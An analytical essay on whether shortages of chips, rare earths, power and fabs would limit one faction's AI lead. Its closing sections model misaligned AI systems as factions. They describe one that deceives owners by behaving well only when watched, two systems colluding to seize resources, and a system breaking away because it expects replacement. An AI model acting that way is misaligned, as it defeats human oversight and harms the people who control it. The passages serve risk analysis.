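Nvidia has lost most of its share of China's AI chip market. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said it held about 95% before the controls, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it held 34% and Huawei held 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). By the time Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic ones.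 China thus accepted a slower build-up of compute to become less dependent on foreign chips, much as Davidson imagines a leader doing.

Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from 2025 export restrictions on the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier rules. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) argues that American firms need sales abroad to pay for their next generation of products. This argument is weaker during a shortage, when TSMC can't make enough chips for everyone, because Nvidia can use the capacity that would have served China to make chips for other customers. The restrictions would cost Nvidia more if the shortage ended.

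### China's controls on rare earths

China started restricting exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, as an early response to the chip controls. Germanium is used in the core of fibre-optic cable, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, and Goujon and colleagues think restricting its supply could stall data-centre construction.

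In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. In October it announced much wider rules. Anyone in the world would need a Chinese licence to trade a magnet across a border if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up at least 0.1% of its content. The same would apply to products made with such magnets. China would have struggled to enforce this everywhere, but even selective enforcement could have disrupted carmakers, robot makers and the companies that build chipmaking machines.

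The October rules never took full effect, because China suspended them for a year after trade talks with the United States. The April licences stayed in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). China could therefore still slow deliveries, but it held back the measure that would have done the most damage.

These controls risk pushing customers to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, though that threat isn't very strong yet. China has supplied about 90% of the growth in world output of cobalt, graphite and rare earths since 2020, and its own factories account for so much of demand that investors have little commercial reason to build anywhere else.

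### Did mutual dependence restrain either side?

The events of November 2026 suggest that needing other people's factories did stop a leader from breaking away, up to a point. On 9 November, China extended its suspension of the October rare earth rules by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Six days later, and days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, the US Commerce Department announced tighter chip controls. BIS (2026), the bureau that runs them, said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round export restrictions.

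The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. It also extends licensing to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and narrows the ways foundries can show that a customer's chips fall outside the controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

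On 24 November, China extended a separate suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, when it could have retaliated by letting its suspended controls return. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reports the view that Beijing wanted to avoid escalation after the summit. But this suspension also lasts only two months, and China kept its ban on exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

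The United States has held back too. It allowed the H200 sales, and Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the US from committing fully to strict controls. Other motives could explain some of this restraint, since Nvidia wanted the sales and both governments wanted a trade deal. Still, each side has kept using milder measures but not its most damaging ones, as one would expect if each can hurt the other badly.

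The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, could test that restraint by pressing the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines in Chinese fabs or selling spare parts for them. Existing controls mostly slow the growth of China's chip industry, but this one could gradually shut down working factories. Goujon and colleagues warn that China could respond by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which are needed to make chipmaking machines.

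## How long would a shared limit last?

If two factions need the same scarce input and one finds a way to do without it, the shortage holds back only the other. For example, if the shortage limits both to doubling their capacity once a year, and a workaround lets one double every six months, that faction's capacity doubles relative to its rival's each year until the rival follows. This widens the gap if the leader finds the workaround first, and narrows it if a laggard does.

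### Designing chips without Nvidia

Google has greatly reduced its dependence on Nvidia by designing its own accelerators, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI, TPUs are the main reason Google owns more AI compute than any other company. But outside factories make them, and they need the same kinds of packaging and memory as Nvidia's chips, so Google still faces the shortage of factory capacity even though it doesn't pay Nvidia's prices for TPUs.

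How much a company gains by designing its own chips depends on whether money or factory capacity is scarcer. Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and its designer sells it for $30,000. A company with $3 billion could buy 100,000 of them or, ignoring design costs, have 300,000 of its own made. If the factories have room for only 100,000, designing its own saves the company money but doesn't get it more chips. It still gets its own place in the foundry's queue, and perhaps a chip that provides more computing power per wafer and per watt.

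Google's rivals are also designing their own chips. In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, an accelerator for running finished models that it designed with Broadcom. The chip went from design to production in nine months, partly because OpenAI's own models helped, and OpenAI says early tests show substantially better performance per watt than the best existing chips. Wang (2026) reports in *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* that Anthropic is building its team in response to the processor shortage. A first chip may not match Google's seventh generation, but if a competitor can produce one in nine months, designing chips in-house probably won't stay exclusive to Google for long. Google also sells its chips to rivals. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

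### Leaving the queue for grid power

Elon Musk's xAI was early to generate its own electricity instead of waiting for the grid. From 2024 it bought or leased dozens of mobile gas turbines for its two sites around Memphis. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, the four data centres that developers had built this way in 18 months had 2 gigawatts between them, and xAI's turbines accounted for 1.5 gigawatts of that. Some of the turbines ran without permits, and xAI is still fighting over them in court.

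Others soon did the same. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 on-site gas plants in the United States with a planned capacity of 115 gigawatts, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Only 4.9 gigawatts were running and another 15.8 were under construction, so most of these plants may be years away or may never be built. If xAI had added nothing to its 1.5 gigawatts, its share of the running capacity would have fallen from about three quarters to less than a third.

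Thomas (2026) reports in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that capacity under construction roughly quadrupled between June and October, and that Anthropic went from an insignificant buyer of on-site gas power to one of the largest. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 75 gigawatts of binding orders for equipment to power AI on site, and says every AI laboratory now uses on-site power.

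For a year or two, xAI was almost the only company avoiding the queue for a grid connection this way. It got its data centres running quickly, but by 2026 it was renting much of that capacity to Anthropic, because getting around one bottleneck doesn't help much if the software is behind. The companies that followed xAI now have to queue for turbines instead. That queue may move faster, since manufacturers can expand without waiting for a new transmission line, but it is another shared limit.

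### Substitutes that anyone can buy

Some on-site power plants use piston engines or fuel cells instead of turbines. Similarly, Samsung's foundry can stand in for TSMC's. Samsung has reportedly won a contract to make Anthropic's chips (Zafar, 2026, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*), and OpenAI might use its foundry too (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*). If both companies get the same substitute from the same supplier at about the same time, neither gains much on the other.

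A substitute widens a lead if one faction finds it first and can keep it to itself. A leader's AI might, for example, invent a strong magnet that needs no rare earths, but the invention would be hard to keep secret once the magnets were in products. In the essay for Forethought, Davidson doubts that a country could stop rivals from getting hold of a chip or a robot and taking it apart. Rivals could still be unable to make a device after seeing how it looks inside, which is why nobody has yet copied ASML's machines.

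### Building a chip factory

Musk's companies are also trying to make their own chips, which is a much harder way to escape a shared limit. SpaceX and Tesla plan to spend an initial $16.8 billion on Terafab, a single site in Texas that would make logic and memory chips, package them and test them, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). The chips would go into Tesla's robots and cars and into data centres in space.

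Terafab would still depend on other companies. It is licensing Intel's 14A manufacturing process and has started ordering equipment from ASML and three other toolmakers, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), in Hungarian. TSMC won't license its technology but might help build and maintain the plant in return for space there.

The reported plans would make Terafab one of ASML's biggest customers. 吴 (2026), in *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单* (in Chinese), relays reports that it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, at about $400 million each. The whole initial investment would pay for 42 of them, with nothing left for buildings. If these were standard machines and ASML expanded as it hopes to until 2028, 100 would be roughly a fifth to a quarter of its deliveries from 2027 to 2030. Musk says ASML and other suppliers have sped up their shipments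 to him. Since ASML expects demand to exceed its supply, that probably means a longer wait for other customers. SpaceX would have escaped the shortage of foundry capacity by taking a large share of the machines that foundries need.

Terafab would also take years to reach volume production. Musk is aiming for the second half of 2028, a date he calls highly aspirational, with "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. If Terafab took the three to five years that TSMC usually takes, counting from the announcement in August 2026, it would get there between 2029 and 2031. Terafab has told suppliers that it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, 700,000 of them for memory. The memory wafers alone would equal nearly a third of current world output, so the target is best treated as an ambition.

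If it worked, Terafab could give SpaceX an advantage in speed as well as volume. Having every step on one site is supposed to cut the time it takes to design a chip to a few weeks, from six to nine months. A rival that still depended on separate suppliers would wait longer for each improvement.

A shortage may push laggards to build their own fabs before leaders do, because a company that already has priority at TSMC has less reason to build one. SpaceX may fit this pattern, since it used the least compute of the five developers that Epoch AI compared at the end of 2025.

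### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. They would collect sunlight directly and need no land, turbines or grid connection. They would still need chips from outside factories, because the first model uses a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. Nvidia may also sell its orbital hardware to other satellite makers, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

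Riley (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* that the licence requires SpaceX to have only one working satellite by November 2033, then 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040. SpaceX also needs approval of a new debris plan before it can use four of the six orbital bands it requested. Musk hopes to launch the first satellite in the third quarter of 2027.

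If each satellite had 100 kilowatts of computing equipment, the 100,000 due by 2035 would add up to 10 gigawatts, less than the 13 gigawatts that Musk's AI companies hope to have by the end of 2027. On that schedule, the satellites would do little to relieve the shortage of power on Earth this decade.

### Claiming the rest of the Sun's energy

In the longer term, space matters much more, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson points out that using all the Sun's energy could raise output by a factor of a billion, if raw materials didn't run short first. Nobody owns that energy yet, and a faction that held a large lead for a while could claim most of it.

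He sees this mainly as a way to make a temporary lead permanent. A leader with 60% of the world's resources, and technology that produces six times as much from each unit as everyone else's, would have 90% of output. The table shows what happens if the others later catch up in technology, with and without a division of space in the meantime.

| | Leader's share of resources | Leader's advantage in technology | Leader's share of output |
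|---|---|---|---|
| While the leader is ahead | 60% | 6 times | 90% |
| Others catch up, nobody has claimed space | 60% | none | 60% |
| Others catch up, but factions first claimed space in proportion to output | 90% | none | 90% |

In the last row, Earth's resources are too small to affect the result. The leader keeps 90% because it divided up space when its technology was furthest ahead.

Davidson's argument is weaker for a leader that has only 60% of output when factions start claiming space. The leader would need far more than 60% of space to become dominant, but it would probably get about 60%, especially if the others foresee what will happen when it takes everything. He suggests that the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, or that the first to arrive might have a decisive advantage, but he doesn't try to settle the question.

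Greater size alone probably wouldn't be enough. Suppose factions divide space in proportion to some power of their output. With a power of 1, a leader with 60% of output gets 60% of space, and with a power of 2 it gets 69%. The leader would need a power of about 5.4 to get 90%, and more than 11 to get 99%. Some contests favor size that steeply, such as wars, where the stronger side may take everything, but Davidson's route to dominance is meant to work without aggression.

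Arriving in space early could matter more if machines there can build copies of themselves. Suppose the leader starts six months before the others with 1.5 times their capacity. If its machines double every 14 months, the leader will be about twice as large as the others when they arrive, with 67% of the total. If the machines double every month, it will be 96 times as large, with 99%. So the premise is believable for monthly doublings but doubtful for the growth rates Binder estimates for present methods.

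Satellite licensing is an early, small-scale example. The FCC found that its rules don't limit how many satellites one company can have, and it rejected objections from Amazon, which had called SpaceX's plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan." Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, has applied for up to 51,600 data centre satellites. If both companies launched everything they asked for, SpaceX's million satellites would make up 95% of the total. But launching a million satellites is much harder than applying to launch them, and SpaceX's licence doesn't stop others from applying.

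### One company against the rest of the world

To become dominant, a single company would have to expand much faster than a country would. In Davidson's example, the company has $1 trillion of capital and nine months before a rival catches up. Buying half of the world's $400 trillion at $1 trillion a year would take 200 years, so the company would need capital that reproduces itself.

| Time for the company's capital to double | Its capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
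|---|---|---|
| One month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| Two months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| Three months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| One year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Only monthly doubling meets the deadline, and only if the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow. If everybody else's capital doubled once a year, the company would need about 9.4 months and would miss the deadline by two weeks. But much of the world's $400 trillion is in things like shops and offices, which wouldn't help an automated economy grow. If only a tenth of it were useful, the company could succeed by doubling every 51 days.

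Either way, everything the company needs has to multiply at that speed, including chips and the machines that make them. A company whose lithography supplier expands by 30% a year can't double its chip production every month. The example therefore describes a company that is already free of every shared limit. Davidson considers this outcome plausible but unlikely, partly because the company's own government would have strong reasons to step in before one firm had that much industrial power.

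### When the leader runs out of improvements

A leader might instead be the first to reach a limit that nobody can get past. Suppose technology can raise what a faction gets from its resources by at most about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, and every faction doubles it once a year. If the leader starts three years before a laggard, it will get eight times as much from the same resources from the time the laggard starts until the leader reaches the limit. The ratio will then fall to four after one year and two after two years, and the factions will be level after three.

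The laggard could catch up sooner by copying. Davidson expects a lot of copying after AGI, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and competing American AI companies would want to sell their services to those factories. Some of the factories building robots under the direction of American AI would therefore be in other countries, such as Germany.

Catching up in technology makes the factions equal only if their resources are equal too. By then the leader may have bought the best land and mines, or claimed the energy in space, so the outcome also depends on how much the leader can claim before the laggard catches up. Going from all the sunlight that reaches Earth to all the energy of the Sun takes more than 30 doublings. At one doubling a month, that takes under three years, which a leader with a three-year head start might just manage. At one every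 14 months, it takes about 36 years. In the 13 years before the laggard catches up in this example, the leader would complete 11 doublings and use about a millionth of the Sun's energy. The laggard could still claim plenty of the rest, unless the leader could keep it out of space altogether.

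## What changes if the factions are misaligned AI systems?

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. If several such systems compete, the factions may not match the companies or countries that built the systems. Katja Grace points out that the copies of an AI program might not form a strategic unit, but this assumes that each copy obeys whoever controls it. Copies of one misaligned model could work for thousands of customers in different countries and still act as one faction, because they share a goal that none of those customers chose.

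Nobody has observed a contest between misaligned AI systems. There is evidence about the chips and factories they would need, and about how states have sabotaged one another's projects, but claims about how the systems would behave rest on argument.

### While people own the factories

An AI system can't own a data centre or sign a contract with TSMC. It runs on particular chips because a developer or customer chose to run it there. To get more chips, it can make itself useful to its developer, trade through people who act on its behalf, or find human allies in a company or government. The people involved can refuse in each case.

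Suppose one misaligned system runs on 60% of the world's AI chips and a rival system runs on the other 40%. The owners trust neither and want to keep their chip shares equal, so that neither system grows strong enough to do without people. As in the earlier model of a shared supply, each system's share of the stock moves towards its share of new chips. If the owners give the leader only 40% of new chips, the two systems will have equal numbers of chips once the total stock has doubled. That takes about eight months if the stock triples each year, as it did in 2025, and more than two and a half years if it grows by 30% a year.

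Owners can also act faster by moving existing chips from one system to the other. A developer can stop running its own model at any time, whereas SpaceX has to give Anthropic notice before it takes its chips back.

To balance the systems, the owners have to know which one is running where. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) mentions two methods that could help: verifying the location of chips and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. These methods are meant for agreements between countries, but anyone trying to balance AI systems would need similar information. AI-assisted inspection would also depend on the loyalty of the AI used.

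### What could defeat the owners

Balancing is expensive for the owner who does it. Suppose a company has 100 chips, and each earns $30 a day running the leading system but only $20 running the weaker one. Moving half of them to the weaker system would cost the company $500 a day, but everyone else would share the benefit, so each owner would prefer to leave the balancing to others.

Governments have a similar problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but if they play only once, each sabotages the other. If the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both, such as misaligned AI, cooperation could become worthwhile. This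 result comes from a model, and real governments might not recognise the danger in time.

Owners might hand over their chips willingly. Kokotajlo finds it all too plausible that a leading American company would propose merging its rivals' compute into one national project to beat China, with its own AI running on most of the combined compute. If that AI were misaligned, it would gain control of the bottleneck legally and with the government's help.

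A misaligned system could also gain chips by deceiving its owners about its loyalty. If it behaved well whenever it expected people to notice, the owners might see it as a safe counterweight to a rival system they had already caught misbehaving. They would then move chips to it from the rival, which they had begun to understand.

Even if people judged both systems correctly, balancing would work only while the systems remained rivals. Suppose people control 80% of all resources and each system has the use of 10%. If the systems joined forces to take everything and split it equally, each would get 50% if they won and nothing if they lost. On average, they would gain from trying if their chance of success was above 20%. If people promised to double the share of a system that exposed the plan, and the systems believed the promise, that threshold would rise to 40%. The weaker system would also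 have reason to distrust the stronger one, which could keep everything once people had lost control.

### Could a small faction outgrow everybody else?

People lose control sooner if a faction can use a software lead to build its own industry before anyone reacts. In comments under Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argued that even a small nation could do this with a large enough head start in automating AI research, provided the rest of the world didn't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. He thought a lead of years would definitely be enough, and a lead of months might be. He was writing about nations and companies, but the argument would apply equally to a misaligned AI that had taken one over.

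He first imagined Israel six months ahead of the United States with 5% of the world's compute. He dropped that version partway through because the United States, with more than ten times as much compute, would catch up quickly. So even on his view, a big enough disadvantage in a scarce input can cancel a software lead. He then assumed instead that Israel had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, and that the United States needed six more months to get it. Israel could sell software, drugs and consulting, and spend the income on minerals and factories. If progress ran at 100 times its normal speed, six months would equal 50 years of normal progress in military technology.

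Kokotajlo thinks copying wouldn't help the laggards much, because people would need months or years to work out how to make a new product, and it would be obsolete by then. Davidson replied that the laggards would have good AI of their own, or could rent the leader's, so copying would speed up too. But he accepted that copying could be too slow in a very fast software explosion, where a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster.

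His other reply is that software progress eventually runs out, and the laggards then get AI that is about as good. By then, the leading faction would need more than half of the world's useful physical capital to be sure of staying ahead. The table shows what that would take if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow.

| Faction's starting share of capital | Doublings needed to match everyone else | Doubling time needed to do it in six months | Time needed if capital doubles every 14 months |
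|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 1.8 years |
| 5% | 4.2 | 1.4 months | 5 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.9 months | 7.7 years |

Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether capital could double in less than three months so soon after a burst of software progress. Doubling at that pace would be fast enough for a faction the size of the United States but much too slow for a small one. Kokotajlo and Davidson, neither of whom had measurements, both put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build microscopic robots within three months above 5%, and Kokotajlo puts it below 50%.

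They also disagree about whether a company like ASML could hold out against a leader. Kokotajlo suggests that the leader could steal ASML's data, buy the company, or pay its suppliers to switch to the leader, and build its own machines in under six months. Davidson answers that ASML keeps important knowledge on offline computers and in its employees' heads. He adds that ASML's factories took many years of its suppliers' output to build, so bypassing ASML would take many months. Meanwhile, ASML could hold out for a deal with the laggard, as described earlier.

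That last option disappears if the leader can sabotage the laggard's AI for years. Davidson considers this Kokotajlo's strongest argument. We know that ASML has a monopoly, but nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligent AI would be or how well it could sabotage a rival.

### When factions can use force

Contract and competition law restrain a company because a court can fine it or take its property. A faction with robots that can mine, build and fight for it could ignore the court. A five-year contract for memory would then protect a laggard only if somebody could defend the factory that makes it.

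People keep some leverage over an AI faction until robots can do every essential task, but how much depends on who can do the remaining tasks. If any worker could do them and they made up a twentieth of all work, a faction running industry at its present size would need only one worker in 20, so a boycott would fail unless more than 95% of workers joined. If only ASML's engineers could do them, a boycott by that company alone would succeed.

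An attack could also stop production at a chip factory in a day, and rebuilding would take years. In the earlier example, the factions start with 150 and 100 accelerators and split the yearly supply 80 to 20. Without an attack, they would have 470 and 180 after four years, a ratio of 2.6. If the laggard wrecked the shared factory at the start and rebuilding took four years, the ratio would stay at 1.5, though the laggard would have 80 fewer accelerators. If the supply were split equally, the ratio would fall to about 1.2 without an attack, so the leader would have the motive instead. In general, a faction has a motive to wreck the factory if its share of new chips is smaller than its share of existing ones and it cares more about relative strength than about its total.

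Seizing a working fab is harder than wrecking one. While people run it, the attacker also needs its engineers, and foreign companies have to keep supplying parts. Robots that could run the fab and make its parts would make seizure more worthwhile. But in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon guesses that advanced AI would favour defenders in conventional war. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better targeting makes them easier to hit. If he is right, taking a fab intact will remain harder than wrecking it.

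### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a laggard can use this vulnerability to stop a leader from breaking away. If a state expects a rival to gain complete dominance through AI, it will sabotage the rival's project before that happens. The rival knows this and holds back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike a nuclear deterrent, which threatens revenge for an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it becomes dangerous, so the saboteur doesn't have to reveal itself.

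*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible acts, from cyberattacks and tampering with models up to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threats are stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that present projects are easy targets, because big data centres give off too much heat to be easily put underground and protecting them would use up effort that a company needs for the race. They also say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They give no data for this, but it is believable because fabs take so long to rebuild.

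States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied action against Nazi Germany's nuclear project and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. But the stronger side carried out the sabotage each time, so these cases are poor evidence that a laggard can stop a leader. North Korea also got the bomb anyway. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a closer case, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. But players don't risk a real war, so they are a poor guide to how governments would act, and they may be an even worse guide to how AI systems would.

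### When the threat works and when it backfires

Suppose two misaligned AI factions control all automated industry, the leader with 60% and the laggard with 40%. If the leader expands as fast as it can, it will end up with everything unless the laggard sabotages the leader, and sabotage would also wreck much of what the laggard has. The leader could instead attack first and seize the laggard's industry. The table gives invented values for what each faction would end up with, out of 100.

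| What happens | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their present shares | 60 | 40 |
| The leader breaks away and sabotage fails | 100 | 0 |
| The leader breaks away and sabotage works | 30 | 30 |
| The leader attacks first and wins | 100 | 0 |
| The leader attacks first and fails | 20 | 20 |

If sabotage would work 80% of the time, breaking away gives the leader an average of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44. If the laggard has spread out its means of sabotage so well that an attack by the leader would succeed only 30% of the time, attacking first is also worth 44. Both are worse than the 60 the leader gets by holding back, so it holds back and the ratio stays at 1.5. The laggard's threat is credible because it would end up with nothing if it didn't act.

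Now suppose the laggard keeps its means of sabotage in a few known places, and an attack would succeed 70% of the time. Attacking first is worth 76 to the leader, so it seizes the laggard's industry early. The threat of sabotage provokes this attack, because without it the leader could have taken everything by peaceful growth. The laggard can foresee the attack, and waiting for it leaves the laggard with an average of 6, while sabotaging the leader immediately gives it 24.

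Poor information makes an early attack more likely. An attack with a 45% chance of success is worth 56 to the leader, which is less than holding back is worth. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the laggard will mistake an ordinary project for a breakaway and successfully sabotage it, holding back is worth only 54, and attacking becomes the better choice. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a similar spiral between the United States and China, in which each expects the other to attack it as soon as it seems close to superintelligence.

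### Objections to the deterrence argument

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that MAIM would be reliable even between states. They argue that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and it is unclear which one should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the point at which AI does all the research on its successors does stand out. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to react. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that the gap could be only days or weeks.

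Rivals may also miss progress that comes from better algorithms, which are harder to see than new data centres. AI Frontiers cites DeepSeek, whose cheaply trained R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. With misaligned AI, an observer might not even know which systems belonged to which faction.

The leader can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

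Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a rival's threat to wreck a state's AI project may not deter the state, because it would lose about as much by halting the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such threats would still slow a determined state by making it devote resources to protection.

How well this objection applies to an AI system depends on what the system expects to happen if it holds back. One that already controls a lot of industry has plenty to lose from sabotage, while one that expects its developer to replace it next year has very little. If holding back were worth 10 to the leader in the example instead of 60, breaking away would be the better gamble. Karl Mueller's essay for Kreps and colleagues includes reassurance and rewards among the ways to prevent attacks. These might work on a system with little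 to lose if it had good reason to think people would keep their word.

Other researchers would rather make AI projects harder to wreck. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see some kinds of protection as a drastic escalation. In the example, the effect depends on whose industry is better protected. Protecting the laggard's helps keep the peace because an attack is less likely to succeed. But if protecting the leader's lowers the chance that sabotage works to below about 57%, the leader breaks away.

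Nuclear weapons might restrain a leader that no longer feared sabotage, for the reason Winter-Levy gave Davidson. Fearon agrees, and explains that disarming a nuclear state is so hard because the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, without ever having tested the plan. Davidson replied to Winter-Levy that a large enough economic lead would probably bring the technology to do this eventually.

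Fearon doesn't take a view on AI with goals of its own. The deterrence he describes depends on the threat to destroy cities, and a misaligned AI might not care about cities. A nuclear-armed government could threaten the AI's factories and data centres instead, but some of those might be in the government's own country.
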